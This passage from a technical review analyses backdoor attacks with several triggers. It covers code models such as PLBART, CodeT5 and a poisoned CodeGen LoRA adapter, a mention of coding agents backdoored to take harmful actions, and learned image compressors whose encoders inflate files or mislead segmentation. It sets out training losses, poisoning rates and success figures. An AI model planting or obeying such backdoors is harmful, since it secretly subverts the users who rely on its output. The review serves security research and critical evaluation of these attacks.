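To make the vectors, Li and colleagues divide a list of d numbers into m equal blocks and fill each block with either +1 or −1:

v = (a_1, a_2, …, a_m), where every entry of block a_i is +1 or every entry is −1

Each block has two possible values, so m blocks can form 2^m different vectors, which allows up to 2^m triggers. The attacked models use vectors of 768 numbers. With m = 3, eight vectors would be possible, each made of three blocks of 256 numbers.

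Leaving out constant factors, the training objective is

average of ‖F(x) − F′(x)‖² over clean programs + average of ‖F(x + t_j) − v_j‖² over programs with trigger t_j

F(x) is the vector the attacked model produces for the last token of the sequence, and F′ is a clean copy of the model with fixed weights. The model processes the sequence in order, so the last token's vector reflects the whole program. The clean term keeps the vectors for ordinary inputs close to those from F′, and the triggered term pulls the vector for each trigger t_j towards its assigned v_j.

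The attack fails if the victim's classifier does not read this vector. Some people instead fine-tune the whole model to write out the label as text, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their classification triggers would then do nothing.

There are 2^m available vectors, but they may not be able to reach that many labels. Li and colleagues tried only two triggers for classification, one with a vector of all +1 and the other all −1, and both of their classification tasks had two labels. This is probably the easiest case. Suppose the victim's classifier chooses "defective" whenever w · v + b is positive, where v is the trigger's vector and w and b are learned. Replacing v with −v reverses the sign of w · v, so the two triggers lead to opposite labels unless b is large enough to outweigh that term.

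With more blocks, some of the vectors are much more alike. At m = 8, two vectors can differ in as few as 96 of their 768 entries, and a classifier might well give both the same label. In a task with many labels, there might be some that none of the 256 vectors can produce.

### Edits to a generated program

A model that writes programs has no labels to choose from, so the target is an edit to the correct output. If the correct program consists of the statements y_1 to y_n, the three possible edits at statement k give

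- insertion: y_1, …, y_{k−1}, b, y_k, …, y_n
- deletion: y_1, …, y_{k−1}, y_{k+1}, …, y_n
- alteration: y_1, …, y_{k−1}, ỹ_k, y_{k+1}, …, y_n

where b is a fixed piece of faulty code, in this case an endless loop, and ỹ_k is statement k with an operator changed, for example from "equal to" to "not equal to". Each edit has its own trigger, an inert statement that the attacker places next to the statement to be changed. The choice of trigger therefore selects the edit, and its position selects the place, much as a trigger's position can select the target in a one-to-N attack.

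Li and colleagues planted these backdoors during two ordinary pre-training tasks. In one, the model restores a program with 15% of its tokens hidden. In the other, it writes a program from a description or a description from a program. Descriptions contain no statements to mark, so when the input is a description, the triggers are rare words. In that case, the insertion goes in a random place, the alteration applies to every operator in the program, and there is no deletion trigger.

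The attacker starts from the published weights of two models, PLBART and CodeT5, and continues training for 100,000 steps. On four graphics processors, this took 60 hours for PLBART and 100 hours for CodeT5. Half of the examples in every training task were poisoned, so this attack suits someone who publishes models.

### Results after fine-tuning

Li and colleagues put seven triggers in each of the two models: two for classification, three for turning code into other code and two for writing code from text. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data for five tasks, using seven data sets. The backdoored models stayed within about one percentage point of the clean models on defect detection accuracy, clone detection F1 score and the share of outputs that exactly matched the reference program.

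On the two classification tasks, success rates were between 98% and 100% for both labels. The model's ordinary mistakes at defect detection could again have inflated these rates, but if the triggers had no effect, the rates for the two labels would add up to no more than about 100%. They added up to at least 197% on each task, so both triggers worked.

Results for generated programs varied much more. In each pair of percentages in the table, the first counts only the targeted statement, and the second requires the whole function to be correct apart from the attacker's edit. All figures are for the backdoored CodeT5.

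| Task | Exactly right without a trigger | Insertion | Deletion | Altered operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | 66.7% | 96.2% / 55.2% | 87.1% / 31.9% | 66.5% / 40.5% |
| C# to Java | 66.0% | 99.8% / 61.3% | 57.8% / 33.9% | 59.6% / 38.2% |
| Repair, shorter functions | 20.4% | 66.2% / 9.9% | 80.1% / 18.5% | 38.1% / 8.2% |
| Repair, longer functions | 6.6% | 64.3% / 3.6% | 86.5% / 5.0% | 66.6% / 6.2% |
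| Java from text | 21.2% | 83.8% / 11.7% | not tried | 14.1% / 6.0% |

The gap within each pair mostly reflects the model's ordinary mistakes. CodeT5 translated Java to C# exactly right 66.7% of the time. If the insertion had no effect on the rest of the translation, the model would insert the statement and translate the rest correctly about 64% of the time (0.962 × 0.667). The actual figure was 55.2%, so the trigger lowered it by about nine points. For deletion, the same calculation gives 58%, far above the actual 31.9%. One possible reason is that the count of successful deletions may include statements that are missing because the model translated the function badly.

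A program can differ from the reference and still run, so an attacker may not care whether the rest of the function matches it. But a function with other mistakes is more likely to fail its tests, and then a programmer will look at it. Neither measure shows how often the victim would get a working program that contained the attacker's flaw.

The 14.1% success rate for altering operators in code generated from text is low for a different reason. An insertion always adds the same code, which the model can memorise, but altering an operator depends on identifying the original one. In translation, the input program contains the original operators. When the input is a description, the model has to infer the code from it, and the target requires every operator to change. CodeT5 generated exactly the right function only about a fifth of the time, so a high success rate would be surprising.

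Li and colleagues think the attacks succeeded more often on CodeT5 than on PLBART because CodeT5 is larger. CodeT5 had the higher success rate in 11 of the 14 comparisons that count only the targeted statement, but in only nine of the 14 that count the whole function. For insertions during the repair of longer functions, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time on PLBART and 64.3% on CodeT5. Comparing two models that also differ in design is not enough to show an effect of size.

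### Several triggers in the same input

Li and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of backdoor interfered with each other by training two more versions of PLBART, one with only the classification backdoors and one with only the generation backdoors. Compared with the model that had both, classification success differed by less than one point and success on the targeted statement by less than three, so the two kinds hardly affected each other. This comparison would not reveal interference among the three code-editing triggers, because none of the models had just one of them.

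Li and colleagues also put all three code-editing triggers into the same input, each next to a different statement. When the input was text, they used two triggers. The success rate for each targeted statement, counted separately, was higher than with a single trigger in 10 of 14 cases. When the model repaired shorter functions, the success rate for altering operators rose from 36.8% to 74.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that more triggers make an attack more likely to succeed. However, this test could only use functions with room for three edits, so the programs may not have been the same as in the single-trigger tests.

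All three edits appeared in an otherwise correct function 16.3% of the time when translating Java to C#, and 19.0% of the time in the other direction. These rates were only slightly below those for deletion alone, 19.6% and 20.2%. The backdoors can evidently all work in the same program, and the hardest edit seems to limit how often all three succeed.

### Surviving the victim's training

The victim's data contain no triggers, so fine-tuning never directly corrects the model's response to them. It weakens a backdoor only as a side effect of changing weights that the backdoor uses. Li and colleagues chose rare words as text triggers partly because fine-tuning would be unlikely to alter the model's representations of them.

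The learning rate sets the size of each training step, so it affects how far the weights move. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored PLBART on repairing shorter functions, using five learning rates for 30,000 steps each, and measured how often the insertion trigger worked.

| Learning rate | Insertion success |
|---|---|
| 0.00002 and 0.00005 (commonly used) | fell at first, then levelled off near 65% |
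| 0.0002 | low after 30,000 steps |
| 0.0005 and 0.001 | collapsed within about 1,000 steps |

This backdoor therefore survives normal fine-tuning but not aggressive fine-tuning. A high learning rate may also destroy what the victim wanted from the pre-trained model, but Li and colleagues recorded only the attack's success in this test, so we can't tell whether it did. The test covered only one trigger, one task and one model.

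Research on general language models has found less durable backdoors. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that representative attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tested only one round, so their backdoors might also fade if one victim published a fine-tuned model and another trained it further. The 2025 paper also proposes an attack with a trigger chosen so that training on clean data reinforces the backdoor.

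The length of the target may also matter. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) planted backdoors that produce fixed responses of up to 10,000 characters, such as pieces of code, and found that harmless fine-tuning weakened the backdoors.

### Confusion between triggers

A model with several triggers may respond to one trigger with the output meant for another. A preprint posted in July 2026 tested this on CodeGen-350M, a model with 350 million parameters that completes Python programs. The experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. People often share adapters online, so a poisoned one could spread easily.

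The researchers tried eight triggers. Three were comments of the kind that programmers write, and five were structural changes, namely a renamed variable, a renamed function, a number rewritten as a sum and two inert statements. Each trigger's target was a particular malicious line that the model should add to its output. (The preprint says that there were 61 poisoned models, but its own list adds up to 51, one of them clean.)

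One model learned the three comments together, and another learned the five structural triggers, with 5% of the 17,715 training programs poisoned in each case. The researchers then gave the models each trigger in turn and counted how often each malicious line appeared. The results form a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each trigger and a column for each trigger's target. These are the averages:

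| | Three comments | Five structural triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger's own target | 89.3% | 29.2% |
| Another trigger's target | 0.33% | 23.4% |
| Ratio of the two | 268 | 1.25 |
| Any target, with no trigger present | 2.0% | 17.5% |

The model distinguished the comment triggers from one another almost perfectly, but it hardly distinguished between the structural triggers. For example, when the input contained the renamed variable, the model produced that trigger's target 38% of the time and the other four triggers' targets between 16% and 35% of the time.

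Some of this confusion comes from the design of the experiment, because the five structural triggers had only three different targets. The renamed variable shared its target with one of the inert statements, and the renamed function shared its target with the other. A correct output therefore also counts as confusion in four of the 20 cells for wrong targets. This inflates the measured confusion, although the preprint argues that it makes the measure conservative and that the true confusion may be even greater. If those four cells match the 29.2% average for correct targets, the other 16 average about 22% and the ratio rises only from 1.25 to 1.33, so the structural triggers are still badly confused.

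For the renamed variable, the rates of the three target lines add up to roughly 80%, counting each target once. If the model rarely wrote two malicious lines in one output, it seems to have reacted to the renamed variable about four times in five, but its choice of malicious line depended little on which trigger was present. The rates for the three lines also roughly follow how many triggers used each in training.

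### Triggers the model never trained on

The researchers next took models trained on a single structural trigger and tested them with the other four. The model trained on the renamed variable produced a malicious line 58% of the time for its own trigger, and between 42% and 50% of the time for triggers it had never seen. The researchers conclude that such a model learns to react to code that looks unusual, without learning which change it saw.

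This is plausible, but to show that unusual code was the cause, the researchers would need to measure how often each single-trigger model reacts to clean programs. The preprint instead compares the rates on triggered programs with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to 2% on clean ones. That is much too low for structural triggers, since the model with all five reacted to 17.5% of clean programs at the same poisoning rate. The model trained on rewritten numbers reacted to every kind of trigger between 45% and 49% of the time, and might have reacted almost as often to programs with no trigger.

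The renamed function appeared to be an exception, because the model trained on it reacted to the other triggers no more than 7% of the time. The preprint suggests that a changed function name is easier to recognise. This test can't show that, because the model responded even to its own trigger only 5% of the time, compared with 55.5% in an earlier test at the same poisoning rate.

Comments can also activate a backdoor by accident. Models trained with a single comment as the trigger responded to an ordinary English paraphrase of it 14.5% to 22% of the time, although their training data contained no paraphrases of it.

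### How much the triggers interfere

The preprint measures interference as a trigger's success rate when trained alone minus its success rate in the combined model. At a 5% poisoning rate, the comment triggers lost less than two percentage points, while the structural triggers lost between 11.5 and 31. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* found similarly little interference between three trigger phrases in general language models, and suggests that each phrase occupies its own region of the model's internal representations.

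The preprint concludes that structural triggers compete for limited space in the adapter. However, its comparison fixes the total number of poisoned programs, so a structural trigger has about 885 when trained alone and 177 when it shares the model with four others. Results at other poisoning rates allow a comparison with the same number of poisoned programs per trigger.

| Structural triggers in the model | Total poisoning rate | Poisoned programs per trigger | Average success rate |
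|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 177 | 4.1% |
| Five | 5% | 177 | 31.0% |
| One | 5% | 885 | 52.1% |
| Five | 20% | 709 | 71.2% |

With 177 poisoned programs each, the structural triggers worked much better together than alone. At the higher poisoning rates, five triggers together with 709 programs each did better than single triggers with 885. The poisoned programs for one trigger apparently helped the model respond to the others, though less than the same number of extra programs for those triggers would have. Part of the gain is not specific to the triggers, because the combined model also inserts malicious lines into more clean programs. Even so, the results are more consistent with the triggers reinforcing each other, as similar image triggers do, than with them competing.

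### Comments and code structure

The researchers also looked for the backdoors within the model. Backdoors triggered by comments mainly changed weights in the attention layers, which let the model draw on earlier parts of the text. Those with structural triggers mainly changed the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. When the researchers disabled parts of the model one layer at a time, they found that each comment trigger depended on a different set of 11 to 13 of the 20 layers. The structural triggers depended on 8 to 19 layers, and these sets overlapped heavily. This matches the confusion matrix, although disabling part of a layer can also disrupt a model's ordinary output.

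The researchers attribute these differences to the kind of trigger, but the two groups differed in other ways. There were three comments and five structural triggers, so each comment had about 295 poisoned programs and each structural trigger 177. The comments all had different targets. The researchers measured the confusion at a 5% poisoning rate, when the model was still far from fully learning the structural triggers. At 20%, the success rate of those triggers was more than twice as high. The model might have learned to distinguish the structural triggers with more training.

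Still, the kind of trigger probably matters. One of the inert statements, when trained alone, succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 88.5% to 95% for single comments, although it too was identical in every program and was inserted into as many poisoned programs. A possible reason is that comments usually describe the code that follows, so a model that completes programs has already learned to use them to predict code.

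Structural triggers can be stronger and easier to tell apart than this. In Ye and colleagues' tests on CodeBERT, inert statements worked well even at a 1% poisoning rate. Li and colleagues used three inert statements to select three different edits, and the model often made the right one. They had far more poisoned data and trained all the model's weights, which may be why their triggers remained distinct.

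### Triggers that have to appear together

Research on code models does not seem to include N-to-one attacks yet, which need all N triggers at once. The closest experiment is by Ye and colleagues, who combined two stylistic patterns into one trigger for a defect detector based on CodeBERT. When used alone with 1% of the training data poisoned, an unusual type of loop worked 31.7% of the time, and three ways of writing an increment each worked between 6% and 11% of the time. Pairing the loop with one of the increments raised the success rate to between 56% and 75%. At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the pairs did no better on average than the loop alone.

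Even the gain at 1% is uncertain. In another experiment with the same model, data set and poisoning rate, Ye and colleagues report a success rate of 67.4% for the loop alone, about the same as the average for the pairs. Like the image version of an N-to-one attack, the method has no training examples that show half of the trigger with the correct answer, so one pattern alone may often be enough to activate the backdoor.

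*MetaBackdoor* (2026) shows how an attacker can add those missing examples, in a backdoor for general language models that requires both a particular word and an input above a certain length:

f(x) = target if x contains the word and length(x) ≥ τ; otherwise f(x) = the normal output

The training data include all four combinations of the two conditions, and only examples that meet both have the malicious output. The word tends to dominate because it is easier to learn than the length, so the attacker has to choose the lengths of the training examples carefully. The same approach should be possible with two stylistic patterns in a program, though one might dominate there too.

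### Larger code models

The experiments with several independent triggers used code models with at most 350 million parameters. Researchers have planted backdoors in much larger code models, such as the 70-billion-parameter model attacked by *Poison with Style*, but these attacks generally use one trigger. A larger model has more capacity to keep triggers separate, but may also be better at learning what similar triggers have in common, so it is hard to predict whether confusion between triggers would rise or fall with model size.

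In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) attacked coding agents, which run commands and change files as well as writing code. Their design has one trigger and one target, a harmful action that the agent carries out on the user's computer. The attack's success rate reached 96.2% in tests on two recent open-weight models, with three agent programs and three harmful actions. Planting the backdoor made the models worse at coding, and restoring their performance required a further stage of training.

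The attacker can make the backdoor work in any of the agent programs or restrict it to one. A restricted backdoor is much like an N-to-one attack because it activates only when the trigger appears and the victim is using the right program. Syros and colleagues also train the model on copies of the poisoned examples with the trigger removed and the normal output restored, so that it learns to respond to the trigger rather than the surrounding text. The July 2026 experiments with structural triggers had no such pairs of examples with and without the trigger, and adding them might have reduced false alarms.

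## Several triggers in one image compressor

A learned image compressor has no labels to falsify, because the correct output for each image is the image itself. Adding triggered images to the training set would therefore only teach the compressor to reproduce them faithfully, including the faint trigger pattern.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger*, therefore planted their backdoors by changing the model's weights. The slides for their conference talk give a more ordinary reason to avoid poisoning: it isn't feasible when the training images are trusted or hard to alter, for instance because they come from secure cameras. Largely the same team published an extended version of the attack in 2024.

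### Changing only the encoder

The attacker starts with a trained compressor and fine-tunes its encoder on public images, leaving the weights of the entropy model and decoder unchanged. Yu and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't have the original training data, so they trained the compressors on one dataset and planted the backdoors with another, consisting mainly of 100,000 photographs from ImageNet.

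This restriction makes the attack more practical. A device can recover the values in a compressed file only if its entropy model gives exactly the same probabilities as the one used to write the file, so an attacker who changed the entropy model would have to replace it on every device that opens the files. The same is true of the decoder. A changed encoder only has to be installed where the files are written, and everyone else's software can still open them.

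In 2024, Yu and colleagues also tried changing the decoder instead. These attacks worked less well, and they couldn't make files larger because the decoder runs after the file has been written.

The attacker still has to get the victim to use the altered encoder, and has to add the trigger to an image before the encoder compresses it. Adding the trigger is easier on a website that compresses its users' photographs, because the attacker could upload an image that already contains it. In a car that compresses its own camera footage, the attacker would need to alter the images between the sensor and the encoder, and someone with that much access might have easier ways to do damage.

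### A trigger made of frequencies

The trigger is a change to an image's frequencies. To make it, a small network uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a patch of pixels as a sum of wave patterns. For a patch of n by n pixels with brightness b(i, j), the amount of the pattern with frequencies u and v is

C(u, v) = k_u × k_v × sum over i and j of [ b(i, j) × cos(π(2i + 1)u / 2n) × cos(π(2j + 1)v / 2n) ]

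where k_u and k_v are scaling constants. C(0, 0) is proportional to the patch's average brightness. Small values of u and v describe slow changes across the patch, and large values describe fine detail. An inverse transform turns the amounts back into the same pixels. JPEG uses this transform too, and saves space by storing the fine detail coarsely, since people hardly notice.

The trigger generator cuts the image into patches that don't overlap, transforms each one, adds a pattern and transforms the result back. If x_k is the k-th patch, its triggered version is

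T(x)_k = inverse transform of [ transform of x_k + w_k × s ]

All patches share the pattern s, but each patch k has its own weight w_k, so the generator can make the trigger stronger in some parts of the image than in others. Because the generator adapts to each image, "trigger" here means a learned rule, as it does with the graph generators. Each backdoor has its own generator.

Earlier frequency triggers were less flexible. The FTrojan attack also works patch by patch, but it adds fixed amounts at two fixed frequencies. Some other attacks transform the whole image at once, which ties the trigger to one image size, but a compressor has to accept images of any size.

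The generator changes only 64 frequencies in the middle of the range. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Backdoor Attacks against No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models via a Scalable Trigger* that a closely related trigger uses middle frequencies because changes to low frequencies are easy to see and changes to high frequencies are easy to destroy. Their patches are 16 by 16 pixels, so each has 256 frequencies.

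To keep the trigger invisible, training adds a penalty to the generator's loss:

γ × max( mean squared difference between x and T(x), ε² )

Yu and colleagues set the limit ε to 0.005 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is about 1.3 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The penalty is constant for changes below this limit, so making the trigger fainter doesn't reduce the penalty. Above the limit, the penalty rises with the size of the change. A triggered image at the limit has a PSNR of 46 dB relative to the original, and is much closer to it than the compressor's output is.

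Changes to the generator's design made little difference to file size. With one trigger for inflating files, the full design produced 9.45 bits per pixel. The figure was 9.08 without the patch weights and 9.27 without a selection step that helps form the shared pattern. It was 9.08 with fewer frequencies and 9.14 with more. Every version made the files about 35 times as large as normal.

### Larger files and ruined pictures

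An ordinary compressor learns by minimising R + λD, the file size plus the weighted distortion. To inflate the files of triggered images, Yu and colleagues first wrote the loss as

R(x) + λD(x) + α × D(T(x)) − β × R(T(x))

The last term has a minus sign, so training favours large files when the trigger is present. The term before it keeps the triggered picture intact, so a person who opens the file sees nothing wrong. The attacker has to find good values for α and β, because if one of these terms is much larger than the other, the smaller one has little effect on training.

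Their "dynamic" loss removes α by taking the larger of the two distortions:

R(x) + λ × max( D(x), D(T(x)) ) − β × R(T(x))

Suppose an image has a distortion of 40 and its triggered copy has a distortion of 60. This part of the loss uses the larger value, 60, so it reduces only the triggered copy's distortion. If that distortion falls below 40, the clean image's distortion becomes the larger one and training reduces it instead, which keeps either from staying far above the other.

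Compared with one setting of the older loss, the dynamic loss raised the size of triggered files from 8.52 to 9.45 bits per pixel. It also lowered the PSNR of clean images by about 0.2 dB and made their files 4% smaller. A better choice of α for the older loss might have closed some of the gap. The dynamic loss is easier to use because it has one fewer weight to tune.

The loss for ruining the picture is a mirror image:

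max( R(x), R(T(x)) ) + λD(x) + βλ × PSNR( x, f(T(x)) )

Here f compresses an image and then decodes it, so the last term is smallest when the decoded picture is as far as possible from the original. The maximum now applies to the file sizes, which stops the trigger from making the file suspiciously large. PSNR may work better here than squared error. It depends on the logarithm of the error, so the reward for further damage tapers off and is less likely to overwhelm the rest of the loss.

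Yu and colleagues tested both attacks on two compressors, AE-Hyperprior at eight quality settings and Cheng-Anchor at six. For comparison, they adapted LIRA, an earlier attack that also trains a trigger generator and a victim model together but adds its trigger directly to the pixels. LIRA increased file size less and failed to ruin pictures at the low quality settings, while the frequency trigger worked at all of them. On AE-Hyperprior at the third setting, triggered pictures had a PSNR of 3.46 dB with the frequency trigger and 6.31 dB with LIRA. Both sets of pictures are unrecognisable by ordinary standards, so the frequency trigger's main advantage is at the settings where LIRA failed.

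### Misleading a later vision model

Programs as well as people look at decoded images, and a backdoored encoder can mislead a program without visibly damaging the picture. Yu and colleagues write the loss for one image as

L(x) + α × L(T(x)) + β × ℓ( h(f(T(x))), η )

L is the ordinary compression loss, h is a pretrained vision model with frozen weights, and η is the output the attacker wants from h. The encoder learns to introduce small errors in the decoded image that push h's output towards η.

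The main example is semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a street scene as car, road, building and so on. The experiments use Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with 2,975 training images and 500 validation images. The attacker wants the model to label cars as road, so the target is the model's own labels for the clean image with "car" changed to "road". The trigger covers only the pixels the model labels as car, so the attacker has to run a segmentation model on each image before adding the trigger.

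The success rate counts pixels:

(pixels labelled car without the trigger and road with it) / (pixels labelled car without the trigger)

The tests used a segmentation model built on a different network from the one used in training. The table gives the results on Cheng-Anchor, where a higher quality setting produces better pictures and bigger files.

| Quality setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
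|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency trigger | 76.4% | 81.0% | 82.0% | 66.6% | 64.9% | 58.4% | 71.5% |
| LIRA | 6.0% | 79.6% | 67.7% | 65.6% | 65.7% | 56.5% | 56.9% |

Most of the frequency trigger's advantage comes from the lowest setting, where LIRA failed. Without that setting, the frequency trigger averages 70.6% and LIRA 67.0%. The attack also weakens at the higher settings, probably because they penalise distortion more heavily and leave the encoder less room to introduce misleading errors. The difference between the decoded pictures with and without the trigger was less than a third as large at the sixth setting as at the second.

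The 82% success rate is the share of car pixels that lose their label, not the share of cars that disappear. Nearby cars dominate the figure because they cover many more pixels than distant ones. A driving system might still brake for a car if a fifth of its pixels keep their label, but the experiments only measured labels on photographs and didn't include a driving system.

### Removing identity from faces

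Yu and colleagues also present a benign use, which they call "attacking for good". The trigger makes the compressor remove the features that a face-recognition program relies on, while the picture stays close to the original. A person could add the trigger to a photograph before posting it on a site that compresses uploads.

A face recogniser turns each face into a list of numbers and compares two faces by the cosine similarity of their lists. The loss therefore replaces the penalty for missing a chosen label with

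β × cosine similarity between h(f(x)) and h(f(T(x)))

and training reduces the similarity between the decoded picture with the trigger and the one without it.

They tested the idea on 100 pairs of celebrity photographs. The recogniser was right more than 90% of the time on clean decoded images. With the trigger, its accuracy was 3% at the lowest quality setting, 29% at the third and 56% at the sixth. The six results average 28.8% (the paper prints 28.3%), compared with 35.3% for LIRA. At the sixth setting, LIRA did better by one pair of photographs.

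So the protection is strong only when the pictures are heavily compressed. Someone who shares a high-quality portrait would still be recognised more than half the time, and a friend would presumably recognise them in any of the pictures. It is also unclear why the feature should be a backdoor, since a site that wanted to protect its users could offer an openly documented privacy setting, and other sites would have no reason to install the altered encoder. The same method also has hostile uses, such as keeping a wanted person's face from matching a watch list.

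### Four triggers in one encoder

To plant several backdoors together, Yu and colleagues add up the losses. If L_o is the loss for objective o and a_o is its weight, the encoder's weights minimise

sum over all objectives o of a_o × L_o

Each trigger generator minimises only its own loss plus the visibility penalty:

L_o + γ × max( mean squared difference between x and T_o(x), ε² )

In every training step, the attacker runs clean images and images with each kind of trigger through the compressor, updates the encoder on the summed loss, and then updates each generator separately. The attacker trains the encoder that the victim will use, so each generator can adapt to it directly, without the surrogate that the attacks on graph networks need.

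Adding a trigger also doesn't leave fewer training examples for the others, unlike in data poisoning at a fixed rate. Each L_o contains its own term for clean images, so adding triggers doesn't reduce the weight of clean performance in the sum. The triggers still have to share the encoder's capacity.

Yu and colleagues tested Cheng-Anchor at its third quality setting with four triggers. One trigger increases file size, and another badly degrades image quality. The other two attack segmentation, causing cars to be labelled as road and vegetation as buildings. They measured file size and PSNR on Kodak, a standard set of 24 photographs, and tested the segmentation attacks on Cityscapes.

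| Trigger | Measure | Only trigger in the model | One of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size | bits per pixel | 9.45 | 9.05 |
| Picture quality | PSNR | no figure for this compressor | 5.0 dB |
| Car to road | pixels relabelled | 82.0% | 78.2% |
| Vegetation to building | pixels relabelled | no figure | 95.3% |

Sharing the encoder reduced the size trigger's effect by about 4% and the car-to-road trigger's by 3.8 percentage points. These losses are small. The size trigger lost about as much when Yu and colleagues removed the patch weights from its generator. The 95.3% for vegetation is high, but there is no single-trigger result to show whether sharing the encoder lowered it.

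Clean images averaged 0.26 bits per pixel, which is about 13 kB for a Kodak photograph of 768 by 512 pixels. At the size trigger's 9.05 bits per pixel, the same photograph would take up about 445 kB, 35 times as much, though still well below its uncompressed size of 1.18 MB. An operator could easily notice such a large file, whereas the segmentation triggers produce neither a large file nor a visibly damaged picture.

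The quality trigger's PSNR of 5.0 dB corresponds to a typical error of 56% of the range from black to white, compared with about 3% for a clean image. The triggered output was further from the original than a uniform mid-grey rectangle would have been. Such a rectangle has a PSNR of at least 6.0 dB against any photograph, because no pixel can be wrong by more than half the range.

The backdoored encoder performed much like the original on clean images. PSNR fell from 31.08 to 30.85 dB, and file size fell from 0.275 to 0.260 bits per pixel. A lower quality setting would also make images slightly worse and files slightly smaller, so a customer would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

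The same results suggest that the size and quality triggers don't activate each other's effects. With the size trigger, the decoded pictures had a PSNR of 31.09 dB, as good as clean ones. With the quality trigger, the files took 0.224 bits per pixel, slightly less than clean ones. In the code model with five structural triggers, however, each trigger often produced another's output. The joint training may explain the difference. If the compressor's two triggers began to produce each other's effects, both of their losses would rise, and training would make the triggers more distinct. Training can't adjust a renamed variable or an inert statement in this way, because it is fixed in advance.

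This evidence covers only one pair of triggers. The results don't include file sizes or PSNR for images with the segmentation triggers, or any test with two triggers in the same image. As with the graph generators, they also don't show how much of each effect the same triggers would cause in an unaltered model.

### More compressors and other vision models

The 2024 version tests the attacks on five compressors, up from two. Yu and colleagues mention only STF and HiFiC as additions in the text, but their experiments also include CDC. STF is built on transformers. HiFiC and CDC are generative, so their decoders fill in some plausible detail that the compressed file doesn't store. CDC does this with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Backdoors in the encoder therefore aren't limited to the two older designs.

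They also repeated the four-trigger test, replacing the vegetation trigger with the one that removes facial identity.

| | Original model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, PSNR | 32.85 dB | 32.41 dB |
| Clean images, bits per pixel | 0.412 | 0.390 |
| Size trigger, bits per pixel | | 12.39 |
| Quality trigger, PSNR | | 4.3 dB |
| Car to road, pixels relabelled | | 89.2% |
| Face trigger, similarity to the clean output | | 0.168 |

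The size trigger made files about 32 times as large as the same model's clean ones, close to the 35 times in the earlier test. The similarity of 0.168 is low, since 1 would mean the recogniser's lists for the two faces point in exactly the same direction. Clean quality fell by 0.44 dB, about twice the earlier loss, and files were again about 5% smaller. Four backdoors with goals this varied can evidently share an encoder, but neither test shows what would happen with ten or twenty.

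An attacker who supplies a compressor usually can't know which vision model will process the decoded images. Yu and colleagues therefore tested the attack on segmentation models and face recognisers that weren't used in training. They also switched from Cityscapes to KITTI and CamVid, two other collections of street scenes, to see whether the attack depended on how Cityscapes images look.

The training loss uses a shifted classification boundary to make the attacks carry over better to other models. The reason is probably that training could otherwise stop when a pixel had only just crossed the boundary, for example when the model's score for "road" had barely overtaken its score for "car". Another model, whose boundary is in a slightly different place, might still label that pixel correctly. Shifting the boundary forces the encoder to push the pixel further, so other models are more likely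 to mislabel it too.

### Evidence from outside the group

All the published experiments with several triggers in one image compressor, including the tests on generative compressors, seem to come from Yu and colleagues, most of whom work at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. No other team appears to have repeated the four-trigger test, so the numbers above depend on one group's implementation and settings. There doesn't seem to be any work yet on backdoors in learned video compressors.

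The group's own attack on image-quality models, from which the explanation of middle frequencies comes, shows what changes when there are labels to falsify. These models look at a picture and predict the score that people would give it. People supply the scores used in training, so an attacker can plant the backdoor by data poisoning. Yu and colleagues use one frequency pattern t and vary its strength α between −1 and 1, aiming for

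f(T(x, α × t)) = y + α × Δ

where y is the true score and Δ is the largest change the attacker wants. With Δ = 40, a strength of 0.5 should add 20 points and a strength of −0.25 should take away 10. This is a one-to-N attack in which the number of targets has no fixed limit. They argue that it can work because a model's output changes roughly in proportion to a small change in its input. The same approach might let one trigger select among many file sizes, but the compression attacks use a separate generator for each objective.

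The closest independent evidence comes from research on sending images by radio. In *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which one network turns an image into a radio signal and another rebuilds the image at the receiver. Earlier attacks on such systems put the trigger in the image, either as an added pattern or as something naturally present, such as a road sign. Wan and colleagues instead used a state of the radio channel, such as an unusual noise level. When the channel is in that state, the receiver shows an image chosen by the attacker.

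The attacker controls the training and, for a share of the images, replaces the correct output with a chosen picture. Whoever runs the training can compare the output with any picture, so the lack of labels is an obstacle only for an attacker who can only add images to the training set.

With noise as the trigger, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on three image datasets. However, this task is easier than the one Yu and colleagues attempted, because the receiver only had to distinguish a good connection from a very bad one and then output one memorised picture. In the main test, the signal was about 32 times as powerful as the noise in normal use and about 1/32 as powerful when the trigger was present. Triggers based on how the signal fades also succeeded more than 99% of the time, but they reduced the quality of normal pictures, with PSNR falling from 43.3 dB to between 37.4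 and 39.9 dB.

*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026), another independent study, uses the compressor to plant a backdoor in a different model. The victim downloads compressed images and trains a classifier on the decoded versions. The attacker controls how the files are encoded, and the victim uses a standard decoder. In the attacks by Yu and colleagues, by contrast, the vision model is already trained and has no backdoor of its own.

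Yu and colleagues first showed that compression destroys many faint triggers. On CIFAR-10, the FTrojan attack succeeded only 12.53% of the time after a learned compressor processed the images, barely above the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. The compressor had removed the high frequencies that the trigger depended on. Their own trigger avoids this problem because it only has to reach the encoder and doesn't need to survive in the compressed file.

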